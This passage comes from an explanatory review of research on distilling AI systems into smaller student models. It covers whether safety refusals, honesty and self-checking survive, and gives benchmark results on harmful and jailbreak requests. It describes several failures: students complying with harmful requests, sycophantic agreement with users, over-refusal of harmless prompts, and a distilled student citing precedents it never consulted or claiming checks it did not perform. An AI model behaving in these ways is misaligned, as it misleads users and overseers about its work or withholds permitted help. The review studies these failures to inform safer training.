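| Gemma 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma 2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Qwen 3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

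On two other benchmarks, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, chat-format training raised compliance by 1.5 to 8.3 points. The students also got better at following ordinary instructions, and improved more with the chat format, so a developer who looked only at task scores would have chosen the less safe version. Training with a reverse KL objective didn't solve the problem either, since the chat-format Gemma student still complied with 41.3% of SORRY-Bench requests.

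It is less clear how much the teachers contributed. In their original versions, the LLaMA and Gemma teachers complied with only 13.3% and 12.1% of SORRY-Bench requests. But the paper's detailed results describe the teachers as fine-tuned, and fine-tuning the Gemma teacher in chat format raised its compliance rate to 46.4%. If that version taught the student, the student may have learned some of its compliance from the teacher. But fine-tuning the Gemma student in chat format without any teacher raised its rate to 53.2%, so a compliant teacher isn't necessary for compliance to rise.

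Budathoki and colleagues also gave the teacher and student different formats. The Gemma student complied with 18.3% of SORRY-Bench requests when only the student used the chat format, 16.9% when only the teacher did, and 51.4% when both did. They conclude that the student's format is the main cause, but most of the loss of refusals appears only when both models use the chat format. The comparison doesn't include task scores, so students in the mixed settings may have complied less because they learned less from their teachers.

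The change also appeared in the models' internal activations, where the researchers estimated the direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. After plain-format training, the Gemma student's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the original, where 1 means no change. After chat-format training, the similarity was 0.53, and the gap between harmful and harmless prompts along the student's new direction was less than half its original size.

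They suggest training in the plain format and deploying in the chat format, but another of their tests makes this less reassuring. When they gave Qwen the SORRY-Bench requests in the plain format, it complied with 44.9% of them before distillation, 54.1% after chat-format training and 57.7% after plain-format training. Plain-format training may therefore have moved some of the damage into a format the main test didn't cover.

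### When the refusals are in the data

Adding harmful prompts to D lets the loss measure how the student responds to them, but the teacher's refusals can still be bad training data. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 prompts, in ten languages, designed to get past a model's refusals. They trained three students on these answers and tested them on a separate multilingual benchmark, where o1-mini itself gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of prompts.

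| Student | Unsafe answers before | After training on all the teacher's answers | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The Llama student's small increase could be noise, but the other two students became reliably less safe by training on a safer model's answers. A judge model classed about a third of o1-mini's answers as "boundary" cases, such as careful discussions of controversial history or replies that steered through an unsafe role play. When the researchers kept only the simple refusals, Gemma still ended up less safe than it began, but the Llama student retained about 70% of the teacher's advantage: (12.5 − 5.9) / (12.5 − 3.1) = 0.70.

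A plausible explanation is that o1-mini can judge how far to go in a careful answer, and the student learns its wording but not that judgement. Giving the student more information from the teacher might not help. Zhang and colleagues cite concurrent work in which training a student to match a teacher's probabilities damaged safety more than training it on the teacher's answers. All three students also lost 5 to 8 points on school mathematics, and filtering the refusals didn't prevent this.

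### Three routes to a reasoning model

Developers often distil models to improve their reasoning, without including any data about refusals or honesty. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested how three training routes affect other behaviour: supervised fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, reinforcement learning with rewards for qualities such as correct answers, and distillation from a stronger reasoning model. They compared each reasoning model (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) with a matched instruction-tuned model and scored only the final answers. The table shows averages for each route.

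| Test | Instruction-tuned | Fine-tuned on reasoning | Reinforcement learning | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 17.72% | 41.93% | 31.37% | 20.28% |
| Toxicity, instructions forbidding it | 13.46% | 40.89% | 20.89% | 13.77% |
| Stereotyped answers, neutral instructions | 4.91% | 4.46% | 14.40% | 10.50% |
| Stereotyped answers, instructions encouraging bias against no particular group | 1.82% | 6.85% | 11.15% | 8.75% |
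| Correct moral judgements | 59.14% | 25.72% | 53.31% | 52.49% |
| Refusals to make those judgements | 0.52% | 82.73% | 15.77% | 32.00% |
| Refusals on events after the training cutoff | 24.52% | 77.39% | 16.66% | 8.15% |

The distilled models stayed closest to the baseline on toxicity, but they gave stereotyped answers about twice as often. They also leaked less personal information. When researchers put personal details in the prompt and asked for them, the distilled models revealed them in 81.47% of cases, compared with 86.30% for the baseline. After three examples of refusing such requests, the distilled models' leak rate was 5.12%, compared with 22.36% for the baseline. After three examples of disclosing the details, it was 49.70%, compared with 96.53%.

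The distilled models declined to make nearly a third of the harmless moral judgements, but they also did poorly on adversarial harmful requests, where refusing was the right response. In the paper's summary comparison, their safety score on these requests was 20%, compared with 80% for instruction-tuned models.

The questions about recent events come closest to a test of honesty, since a model's answer should acknowledge that it has no information about events after its training data ended. The distilled models declined to answer 8.15% of these questions, a third of the baseline rate. The instruction-tuned models got only about 5% of them right, so answering more of them probably meant more wrong answers. Training can also remove expressions of doubt when a teacher has information that its student lacks.

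These figures don't measure how much of a teacher's behaviour survived, because Kini and colleagues compared the students with instruction-tuned models, not with their teachers. The student that answered 92% of the questions about later events copied its teacher well if the teacher answered as many, but lost most of the teacher's caution if the teacher refused half of them. The matched baseline may also differ from the model that the student started from, so it may be the wrong base score for a retention ratio. The routes also overlap, since DeepScaleR, one of the reinforcement learning models, started out as a distilled model.

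Kini and colleagues suggest measuring how far a model's answers have drifted from the baseline, using KL divergence, as a warning sign. Among their 1.5-billion-parameter models, the one fine-tuned on reasoning drifted furthest, and that training method had some of the worst results. But the amount of drift doesn't show whether a model got worse. On the toxicity prompts with neutral instructions, the distilled model drifted slightly further than the reinforcement learning model (357 against 346), although toxicity was much lower with distillation.

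### Stronger teachers and safer students

Choosing a better teacher is not a reliable remedy. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) tested combinations of seven teachers and six students. Each teacher received a harmful or harmless prompt along with the relevant safety policy, and wrote out its reasoning and an answer. The researchers filtered the results, removed the policy, and trained the students on what was left. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers on the training prompts, but their students were not consistently safer, even after further reinforcement learning. Scores on general tests also fell by 48% to 57% when a 14-billion-parameter student learned from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

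The students' unsafe answers seem to be left over from before distillation. On average, a distilled student's token probabilities were closer to those of its base model when it gave an unsafe answer than when it gave a safe one. The failures were also inconsistent, since for many of the prompts that a student failed once, most of its answers were safe when it tried eight times. Pathmanathan and Huang used these findings to build a filter that samples eight answers and picks the one whose internal activations least resemble the base model's. The filter reduced successful attacks by 28% to 35% on average across three benchmarks. However, it has to generate eight answers and run a second model, which cancels much of the saving from distillation.

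*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports an even sharper mismatch. Training Qwen3-8B on SafeChain, a safety dataset of reasoning and answers from the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, raised its rate of harmful responses on the StrongReject benchmark from 4.5% to 39.0%. The same data lowered the rate from 54.0% to 46.3% for an 8-billion-parameter student that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1. The two students started far apart and ended fairly close together, as one would expect if both were moving toward the behaviour in the data. That would help an unsafe student but harm one that was already safer than its teacher's answers.

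### A separate teacher for harmful prompts

A developer can also use different teachers for different prompts. Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, tested this on three models that they had corrupted by fine-tuning them on a useful task mixed with 1,500 harmful examples. The corrupted models complied with over 60% of harmful requests. To repair each model, the researchers trained it to match two fixed teachers: the original model on harmful prompts, and the corrupted model, which still had the useful skill, on task prompts.

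When the researchers repaired and tested the models in their native chat format, compliance fell to about 2% for Llama-2-7B, 5% to 6% for Gemma-2-9B, and 7% to 11% for Qwen2.5-7B. The models kept their skill at writing database queries. In one Llama case, compliance fell from 62.1% to 2.4%, close to the original model's 1.7%, so the student recovered 99% of the safety teacher's advantage. The repair took only 1,500 training examples. Without the task teacher, the repair was about as safe, but query accuracy fell from 0.607 to 0.563.

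This is good evidence that choosing a teacher by prompt works, but it doesn't test on-policy distillation. Despite the title, the published loss is a forward KL on fixed examples, computed over the teacher's most likely tokens. The experiment also restored a safeguard that the same model had until recently, which is probably easier than teaching a new one.

A student repaired in this way can inherit its teacher's weaknesses. When the researchers switched the repaired Llama model to a plain prompt, it complied with 19.7% of harmful requests. The original model complied with 18.6% in that format, so the student was copying its teacher closely, although the researchers treat the result as a limit of the repair. When they repaired in the plain format and tested in the chat format, compliance was still 26.0%, even with 6,500 examples.

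Shang and colleagues tested whether transferred safety survives further training. Their teacher was a small model whose developers had built safety into its original training data, and the student learned on-policy from prompts based on the same data. Later fine-tuning on mathematics raised the student's compliance with harmful requests by 5.00 points, compared with 11.58 points for a model that had only ordinary safety training. The student also remained much more capable than its teacher, scoring 48.20% on general ability against the teacher's 27.42%.

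In *SafeSteer* (2026), the safety teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, which made it useless for ordinary work, but the students learned to refuse harmful requests without copying this habit. For the invoice assistant, a developer could train the student on the checker's verdicts for suspicious invoices and the worker's answers for routine ones. Someone would first have to sort the invoices, and the student would learn to pay any fraudulent invoice that was sorted as routine.

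### Training on the student's own refusals

Lee and colleagues' method, ThinkSafe, uses a frozen copy of the student as the teacher, rather than an outside model. Each harmful prompt is preceded by an instruction saying that the prompt is harmful and the model should refuse. The copy then writes its reasoning and a refusal. It answers harmless prompts without the extra instruction. A separate safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3, discards any unsafe answers, and the student trains on the rest with the instruction removed. This is a form of context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it did with one.

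The reason for using the student's own words is that they change the model less. Let p be the student's current distribution of answers to a prompt, let α be the share of those answers that the classifier accepts, and let p⁺ be the distribution of the accepted answers alone. For any new distribution r that contains only accepted answers:

KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

The first term is the minimum change needed for the student to give only acceptable answers. If the student currently gives them 20% of the time, this term is −log 0.2 ≈ 1.61. The second term is zero only when r = p⁺, so an outside teacher with a different style adds further change. The instruction to refuse also shifts the student away from p⁺, but Lee and colleagues expected this shift to be smaller. They compared ThinkSafe with SafeChain and STAR-1, another set of safety examples from a larger teacher.

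| Model and training data | HarmBench | StrongReject | WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts refused | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 35.1% | 4.5% | 38.4% | 0.4% | 76.1% |
| SafeChain | 41.2% | 39.0% | 36.4% | 1.2% | 78.7% |
| STAR-1 | 24.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 6.8% | 78.6% |
| ThinkSafe | 9.1% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 1.2% | 78.4% |
| R1-Distill-8B before training | 52.3% | 54.0% | 49.7% | 0.4% | 67.7% |
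| SafeChain | 44.5% | 46.3% | 42.5% | 1.6% | 64.1% |
| STAR-1 | 21.3% | 3.5% | 17.6% | 12.0% | 64.5% |
| ThinkSafe | 27.1% | 26.5% | 21.2% | 1.6% | 67.6% |

The three middle columns give rates of harmful responses. ThinkSafe was clearly best for Qwen3-8B. For the R1 student, STAR-1 prevented more harmful responses, but it made the student refuse 12% of harmless prompts and weakened its reasoning.

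The instruction to refuse was essential. Without it, the researchers kept a prompt only if all five sampled answers were safe. A prompt that the student handles safely half the time passes this filter only 3% of the time (0.5⁵), so the student trains mostly on requests it already refuses. Its average score across the four safety tests, where lower is better, was 19.6% before training, 21.3% after training with this method and 4.5% with ThinkSafe.

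Lee and colleagues also tried an on-policy version on a 0.6-billion-parameter student, in which the instructed copy corrected the student's own text during training. The safety average was 28.9%, compared with 29.7% for ThinkSafe, and training took about 37 hours instead of 3. For single questions and answers, fixed examples in the student's own style may be nearly as good as continual correction. *EOPSA* (2026), a related on-policy method, gives its instructed teacher a second prompt for harmless requests that forbids refusals and safety disclaimers.

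Llama-Guard-3 both selected ThinkSafe's training data and judged the harmful responses in the tests, so some of the improvement may be specific to that classifier. Testing with a different judge would help to settle this. The method also assumes that the student can already recognise harm when prompted to look for it. That assumption would fail in the invoice case if the evidence of fraud was in a supplier record that only the checker saw. A student told to refuse that invoice would have to invent a reason, and training on its answer would teach it to make unfounded claims.

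## Training on debates, critiques and revisions

A student that trains only on a system's final answers gets no examples of one part catching another's mistake. Those examples are in the exchanges between the parts. A developer can train the student on these exchanges instead, hoping it will learn from the objections and corrections to check its own work. Researchers have mostly measured accuracy on puzzles, mathematics and exam questions, so there is less evidence on honesty, and it comes from proxies.

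### Turning a conversation into training text

Suppose the invoice worker proposes paying $900 to the new account. The checker objects that the account numbers don't match, and the worker decides to hold the payment and ask a person. A developer could turn this exchange into training text in three ways.

| Training text | What the student learns to write | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Hold the payment and ask a person | The first proposal and the objection |
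| Answer with tidy reasoning | The account numbers differ, so hold the payment and ask | The first proposal |
| Whole exchange as one train of thought | Pay $900. Wait, the account numbers differ. Hold the payment and ask | Which part wrote which words |

None of the versions records that the checker objected without seeing the urgent email. The example still pairs an urgent email with a refusal to hurry, which may teach the student something useful, but a more persuasive email could sway the student.

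If the training loss covers every word of the third version, it rewards the student for writing the bad proposal as well as the correction. A developer can avoid this by keeping the proposal in the text but leaving it out of the loss, so that the student learns only how to respond to the mistake.

Tidying the text can remove the recovery from a mistake, as can filtering for clean runs. In an example from the survey of agent distillation by Luo and colleagues, a coding agent makes a broad change that passes a narrow test but fails the full set of tests, so it undoes the change and writes a smaller one. A student that sees only the smaller change doesn't learn why running the full set was useful.

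### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) is an early example of training on revised answers. A model trained only to be helpful answers harmful prompts, criticises each answer according to a written principle, and rewrites the answer in light of the criticism. The original model is then trained on the rewritten answers, but not on the first drafts or critiques, so it learns to give the revised answer straight away without learning to criticise itself.

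A second stage used reinforcement learning. The model compared pairs of answers according to the principles, and its choices were used to train a preference model that supplied the rewards. *Constitutional AI* reports that crowdworkers preferred the final assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels of harmfulness. That is good evidence for the two stages together, but it doesn't isolate the contribution of critique and revision. It also doesn't give a retention ratio, which would require comparing the student with a model that still drafts, criticises and rewrites every answer.

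### Hiding the user's opinion

Language models tend to agree with their users, even when the users are wrong. Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (Is Something You Might Need Too)*, give the example of a user who asks which actor plays in the band Dogstar and guesses Johnny Depp. Llama-2-70B-chat told the user that this was correct. (It is Keanu Reeves.)

Their remedy uses two model calls. The first rewrites the prompt to remove the user's opinion, and the second answers the rewritten prompt. On 200 trivia prompts containing opinions, this raised accuracy from 62.8% to 80.3%. The model scored 82.0% when given the questions without any opinions, so the method recovered most of the lost accuracy.

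This protection is partly structural. If the first call removes the opinion, the second call never receives it, so the opinion can't affect the answer. A single student model receives the opinion every time and has to learn to ignore it. Weston and Sukhbaatar noted a similar risk in a variant that kept the original prompt next to the rewritten one, since the unwanted text could still affect the answer.

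In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a student could learn this. They used Llama-2-70B-chat as both teacher and student. For each of 6,668 questions, they ran the two-step method 20 times and had the model compose the answer most consistent with the results. They then trained the student on those answers, without the rewritten prompts.

| Test questions | Model alone | Two-step method | Student |
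|---|---|---|---|
| 350 with an opinion | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| 50 without an opinion | 73.8% | 69.3% | 78.6% |

On questions that include an opinion, the retention ratio is (81.3 − 51.6) / (76.0 − 51.6) = 1.2. The student also improved on questions without an opinion, so some of its gain probably comes from answering trivia better. Still, including an opinion lowered the original model's score by about 22 points but did not lower the student's on average. This is encouraging evidence that a behaviour close to honesty can survive when the structure that produced it is removed.

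However, the training and test questions came from the same benchmark, which adds opinions in a few fixed phrasings. The student may have learned to ignore those phrasings without becoming harder to sway in general. Average accuracy can also be misleading, because some of the opinions suggest the right answer, and a model gains points by agreeing with them. A better test would ask each question twice, once with a right suggestion and once with a wrong one, in wording the student had never seen, and count how often its answer changed.

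### Which procedures survived

Yu and colleagues tried three other procedures on the same model. *Rephrase and Respond* restates a question before answering it. *Branch-Solve-Merge*, which they used to judge two competing answers, lists criteria, scores the answers on each criterion in a separate call, and averages the scores. *Chain of thought* writes out the reasoning before the answer. In every case, the student learned to give the result without the intermediate text.

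| Procedure | Test | Model alone | With procedure | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase and Respond | Joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Rephrase and Respond | Tracking coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Branch-Solve-Merge | Agreeing with human judges on MT-bench | 28.1% | 64.5% | 72.4% |
| Chain of thought | School mathematics | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

The last-letter student far outperformed its teacher, partly because Yu and colleagues kept only answers that won a majority vote over eight attempts. Without this filter, the student scored 87.5%. Practice on the task also helped. A student trained on the model's own direct answers, without rephrasing, reached 69.5%.

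Distillation failed completely in mathematics. The training answers were right 57% of the time, but the student needed the intermediate calculations to produce answers like them, and its training had not taught it to write them. A student whose training text contains only the verdict can't be relied on to reproduce a check that depends on several steps of arithmetic.

Branch-Solve-Merge is the closest of these to the invoice assistant's checker, and its student was more consistent than the full procedure. Yu and colleagues tested consistency by swapping the order of the two answers, which shouldn't affect which one wins. The verdict changed on 80.9% of MT-bench pairs with the original model, 21.1% with the full procedure and 9.1% with the student. The researchers had selected for consistency directly by discarding training examples on which the procedure gave inconsistent verdicts. The student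 also used four tokens per verdict, compared with about 2,000 for the full procedure, but a reviewer can no longer read the scores behind each verdict.

### AgentArk: five debaters and one student

In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained students on debates between five copies of a teacher model. The copies first solve a problem separately. In up to two further rounds, each copy reads the others' reasoning and revises its own. Another agent then summarises the final answer. The largest teacher was Qwen3-32B, and the students had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters.

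Earlier methods such as MAGDi, which trains smaller models on graphs of agents' interactions, keep more of the conversation's structure. Luo, Jin and colleagues dropped the agents' roles so that their method wouldn't be tied to one arrangement of agents. They compared three ways of training on the reasoning.

1. **Training on traces.** The student learns to reproduce a successful agent's reasoning and then its answer.
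2. **Training on varied traces.** Another model picks one to three correct solutions that reach the answer by different routes, and the student learns from all of them.
3. **Process-aware distillation.** A reward model learns to score individual steps, giving higher scores to steps that fit the debate's consensus. The student then writes several solutions to each problem, and training favours the ones that score above average.

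In the third method, a solution with score R receives the weight (R − μ) / σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. If four solutions score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the first gets a weight of about +1.3 and the last about −1.3. The reward model's only input is text, so if claiming to have checked something without doing so raises the score, such claims will become more common. The third method took 160 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter student, compared with 6 for the first.

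*AgentArk* gives priority to *corrective traces*, in which an agent makes a mistake, reads the others' criticism and changes to the right answer. These are the most valuable examples for teaching a model to check itself. But the detailed description of the data gives only two selection rules, a correct final answer and a different line of reasoning, and a trace can satisfy both without any correction. Oddly, the paper also reports six traces per question for all four datasets and all three teachers, although a filter for correct answers should remove more traces from harder questions and weaker teachers. It is therefore hard to know how many real corrections the students saw.

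After training, the students scored 4.8% higher on average, slightly below the full debate. The gains averaged 4% to 6% on the kind of questions they had trained on and 1% to 3% on others. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, after training on Qwen3-32B's debates about GSM8K problems.

| Student | Before | Traces | Varied traces | Process-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 88.2% | 86.7% | 87.1% | 89.1% |
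| Llama3-8B | 75.3% | 75.8% | 77.8% | 76.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 51.1% | 63.2% | 66.3% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.1% | 69.7% | 70.8% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 41.9% | 39.0% | 48.7% | 42.8% |

Gemma-7B gained 12 to 15 points, most of the other models gained very little, and two got worse with at least one method. When the researchers left out the reasoning and trained on correct answers alone, Qwen3-8B fell to 81.4% and Llama3-8B to 63.6%. This was a milder version of the failure that Yu and colleagues saw in mathematics.

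The students may not have needed a debate, because the method also worked with self-consistency, which samples several solutions and takes a majority vote without any agent reading another's work. The students may have benefited mainly from good worked solutions, with or without criticism in them.

### How AgentArk measured checking and truthfulness

To find out whether the students reasoned better, Luo, Jin and colleagues had another model, InternLM-2.5-20b-chat, score samples of 100 examples on four qualities.

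| Quality | Before | Traces | Varied traces | Process-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a problem into steps | 2.75 | 3.13 | 3.38 | 3.23 |
| Checking intermediate results | 2.41 | 3.48 | 4.04 | 4.07 |
| Locating errors | 1.97 | 2.19 | 2.91 | 2.78 |
| Overall coherence | 1.88 | 2.25 | 3.07 | 3.96 |

Process-aware distillation has a clear lead only in coherence, although they write that it scored highest on all four measures. Training on varied traces did better on two, and the difference in checking is 0.03, far too small to mean anything with samples of this size.

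The checking score rose sharply, from 2.41 to 4.07, but it measures how much checking the judge saw in the text. This analysis appears to have used the smallest student, Qwen3-0.6B, whose accuracy is in the earlier table. If so, training on traces raised its checking score by more than a point while its accuracy fell by 3 points. The other two methods had almost the same checking score but differed by 6 points in accuracy. With process-aware distillation, the student solved only about 12 more of the 1,319 test problems than before training. The comparison is rough because the judged samples may have come from students trained on other data, but a student seems able to get a high checking score without solving many more problems.

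One of the paper's examples shows how this can happen. The problem is to add up 5 green eggs, 10 blue, 9 pink and 3 yellow. The original model gets 27, then asserts for no reason that the answer is 24, and repeats the calculation several times without resolving the conflict. The student gets 27, restates the steps, and adds that its reasoning is correct and matches the problem. Its answer is much better, but the closing check only repeats what the student has already written. In the debate shown for this problem, all five agents got 27 immediately, so there was no mistake to catch there either.

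The paper's nearest measure of honesty is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions. Process-aware distillation raised the BLEU score of a Qwen3-8B student trained on mathematics debates from 0.603 to 0.663, and its ROUGE-1 score from 0.614 to 0.666. Training on traces barely changed either score. BLEU and ROUGE measure how many words or phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. This can be a poor guide to truth, because an answer that leaves out a single "not" can share almost all its words with the reference and still be false.

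| Answer | True? | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk did check the account number | No | 0.93 |
| Nobody compared the account details | Yes | 0.31 |

A common way of scoring TruthfulQA reduces this problem by counting how often an answer is closer to a true reference than to a false one. Scores around 0.6 seem more consistent with this method, which would make the improvement more meaningful. But even a perfect score would only measure general knowledge, and a model can reject a popular false belief and still misreport what it did with an invoice.

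### Does the student find errors, or only write about checking?

*Training with Harnesses* offers better evidence on both sides of this question. Its method is a form of self-distillation. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of such methods, describes the teacher as the same model with more information, which here comes from running a procedure. The student, Qwen3-8B, answers unaided and is trained on-policy, using reverse KL, to match the teacher, a frozen copy of the original model with the procedure's results in its context.

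One procedure, draft–verify, predicts criminal charges and classifies chemical reactions. To predict a charge, it looks up five similar past cases and drafts an answer, then looks up five cases with the drafted charge and five with different ones before giving a final answer. After training, the student has no past cases to consult.

| | Legal charges (F1) | Chemical reactions (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
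| Model alone | 55.3% | 30.1% |
| Model with draft–verify | 60.2% | 79.0% |
| Student trained on draft–verify | 69.5% | 90.8% |
| Student trained by rewards, without draft–verify | 62.4% | 90.0% |

The retention ratio for chemistry is 1.2, but a student trained without the procedure did almost as well, so learning to draft and verify can't explain most of that gain. The legal result, a 7-point lead over reward training, is more convincing.

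The researchers then had GPT-4o classify 40 of the student's reasoning traces on each task. It classified 97.5% of the legal traces and 90% of the chemistry traces as citing at least one specific past case or example as evidence. For students trained by the two comparison methods, the rate never exceeded 7.5%. Yet the distilled student was given no cases to consult. The researchers conclude that it learned the form of the procedure's reasoning but not the contents of the case collection, and that it still uses this form when its own knowledge is too weak to support the reasoning.

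This is a bad result for honesty. Nobody checked the citations, so some may be accurate memories and others vague references to similar cases. But a model that cites a precedent it hasn't looked up is giving the reader a reason it may not have. Ordinary task scores would not reveal the problem, because the student's accuracy improved at the same time. In the invoice case, the equivalent is a student that writes "the supplier's record confirms this account" because the old checker's messages often contained such a line.

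The second procedure, plan–solve, suggests the opposite. During training, a planner sees the reference solution to a mathematics problem and writes an outline, which a solver follows. Planning before solving raised the original model's average score on four competition tests from 25.6% to 43.5% even without the reference solution, so much of the benefit comes from the procedure itself. After training, the student solved 69.5% of problems in at least one of eight attempts, compared with 66.7% for a student whose teacher saw the reference solution directly.

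On one problem, the student had to count pairs of powers of two that add up to 10. It listed (2, 8) and (8, 2), checked whether they were the same pair, concluded that the order mattered, and reached the correct total of 40. The comparison student counted only one pair and got 39. The student was right in seven of eight attempts, and the comparison student in none. The check affected the answer here. But according to the researchers, the student had received a plan for this same problem during training, with a warning about the order of the pairs, so it may have learned this particular correction rather than a general habit.

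A separate verification step can also fail to test the draft. In the legal example where reattaching draft–verify misled the trained student, the right charge was negligent homicide. The cases meant to challenge the student's draft concerned trespass, rape, murder, theft and drug dealing, so nothing prompted the student to correct it. Without draft–verify, the student had at least listed the right charge alongside the wrong one.

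Whether a self-check is worth having depends on how many errors it fixes and how many correct answers it spoils. If a share q of answers is wrong before the check, the check corrects a share d of those, and it spoils a share f of the right ones, then accuracy changes by

qd − (1 − q)f

Suppose a student is wrong 20% of the time, and when it checks its answers, it changes 2.5% of the right ones to wrong ones. If it corrects half of its mistakes, accuracy rises by 8 points (0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.08). If it corrects only a tenth, accuracy doesn't change, even though the student checks every answer and a judge might give it the top score for checking.

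Evaluators could measure d and f by planting an error in one step of some half-finished solutions, leaving others unchanged, and letting the student continue each one. Neither *AgentArk* nor *Training with Harnesses* reports such a test. For the invoice student, an evaluator could change one digit of an account number partway through a run and see whether the student objects. In other runs, they could withhold the supplier's record and count how often the student still reports that the numbers match.

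## Training on agent traces after the rules and tools are removed

A student model can learn to write critiques because they are text. A harness also has parts such as tools and rules that block actions. To remove these, a developer has to turn their effects into text that the student can imitate. In the simplest case, the only part to remove is a written instruction.

### Removing a prompt

Suppose the invoice worker's prompt says to ask a person before paying more than $1,000. Context distillation trains a student to act as if it could still read that sentence after the developer has deleted it. The teacher receives the prompt c and the invoice x, while the student receives only x. In the early versions of the method, from 2021 and 2022, the student learned from a fixed set of texts. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, have the student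 write its own answer y, without the prompt, and train it to reduce

(1/L) Σₗ KL( S(· | x, y₁…yₗ₋₁) ‖ T(· | c, x, y₁…yₗ₋₁) )

This is the reverse KL loss of on-policy distillation, averaged over the answer's L tokens. If the teacher and student start as the same model, they differ only in the prompt, so a large divergence at a token marks a place where the prompt would have changed the answer.

One of their tests used a safety prompt. The model had to decide whether a statement broke safety standards and explain why. The researchers scored its verdicts on 500 held-out statements from collections of tweets and hate speech.

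| Model | Without the prompt | With the prompt | Student, without the prompt | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7% | 75.3% | 79.6% | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.1% | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1% | 72.7% | 78.1% | 2.5 |

Like the invoice checker's job, this task is to sort text into acceptable and unacceptable. A model can get better at recognising hateful posts without becoming more likely to refuse a request or ask before acting. The students had also trained on similar statements, which probably explains part of their lead over the prompted model.

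The ratios are also sensitive to the experimental setup. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on the same three models, but with their own prompts and twice as many training steps. Their figures give ratios of 0.4, 1.0 and 0.7.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, measured refusals directly. Their teacher was a frozen copy of the student with an extra instruction. For harmful prompts, they tried 30 instructions and kept the one that most often turned an unsafe answer into a safe one. For harmless prompts, the teacher received a different instruction, meant to keep the model helpful. After training without either instruction, Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful responses to harmful prompts fell from 27.3% to 1.9%, averaged over three benchmarks, but its refusals of harmless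 prompts rose from 0.8% to 6.2%. A weaker model, R1-Distill-1.5B, still responded harmfully 32.3% of the time, down from 73.3%.

Fu and colleagues compared instructions that changed the answer from unsafe to safe on between 9% and 78% of prompts. For each of three models, the more answers an instruction changed, the safer the student was. So a developer can check with little effort, before any training, whether a written rule changes the teacher's behaviour. If it doesn't, the student has nothing to learn from it. The tests used single chat requests, though, and the models had no tools with which to do damage.

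### When the prompt comes back

A careful company might train the $1,000 rule into the student and leave it in the prompt too, but this repetition can reduce accuracy. Wang and colleagues tested 14 combinations of model and task, and in 8 of them, restoring the original prompt made the trained student less accurate.

In the question-answering tasks, restoring the prompt had the worst effect on Llama-3.2-3B's answers to medical questions, lowering accuracy from 74.8% to 65.3%. With the prompt, the model gave wrong answers to 15.7% of the questions it had answered correctly without it. On the safety classification task, three of the four models lost about a point or less and the fourth gained 3.7 points, so the average effect was small. Even so, restoring the prompt changed between 4.8% and 7.5% of correct classifications to incorrect ones.

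The likely reason is that the loss function compares the student without the prompt to the teacher with the prompt, so nothing in training controls what the student does when it has the prompt too. Wang and colleagues add a second term that penalises the student for answering differently when the prompt is restored. This reduced the share of overturned answers in 12 of the 14 combinations, and in the medical example the share fell from 15.7% to 1.6%. But in one game where the prompt was still useful after distillation, the student's win rate with the prompt fell from 86.5% to 70.1%. Wang and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

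The invoice company therefore has reason to test the student both with and without its old instructions. The added term could also cause problems later, because it trains the student to behave as though the prompt made no difference. If the company lowers the limit to $500, it needs to check that the student follows the new instruction. The gate doesn't have this problem because the student never reads it.

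Distilling one prompt can also damage unrelated behaviour. When Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the medical prompt, its accuracy at classifying harmful statements dropped substantially as training went on.

### Removing a whole harness

A prompt gives the model instructions, but a harness can also act for the model or stop it. In *Harness-Zero*, Ye and colleagues distil all of these functions into the small model Qwen3.5-9B for three kinds of task: editing spreadsheets, using several simulated apps, and working out which chemicals could produce a given molecule.

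1. The small model attempts the training tasks with a minimal harness, whose only tool runs commands in a Linux sandbox. Other agents study its failures and build a specialised harness of tools, written advice and blocking rules. They do this for three rounds, each time on the tasks that the model still gets wrong, and they may add only fixes that would help with a whole class of tasks.
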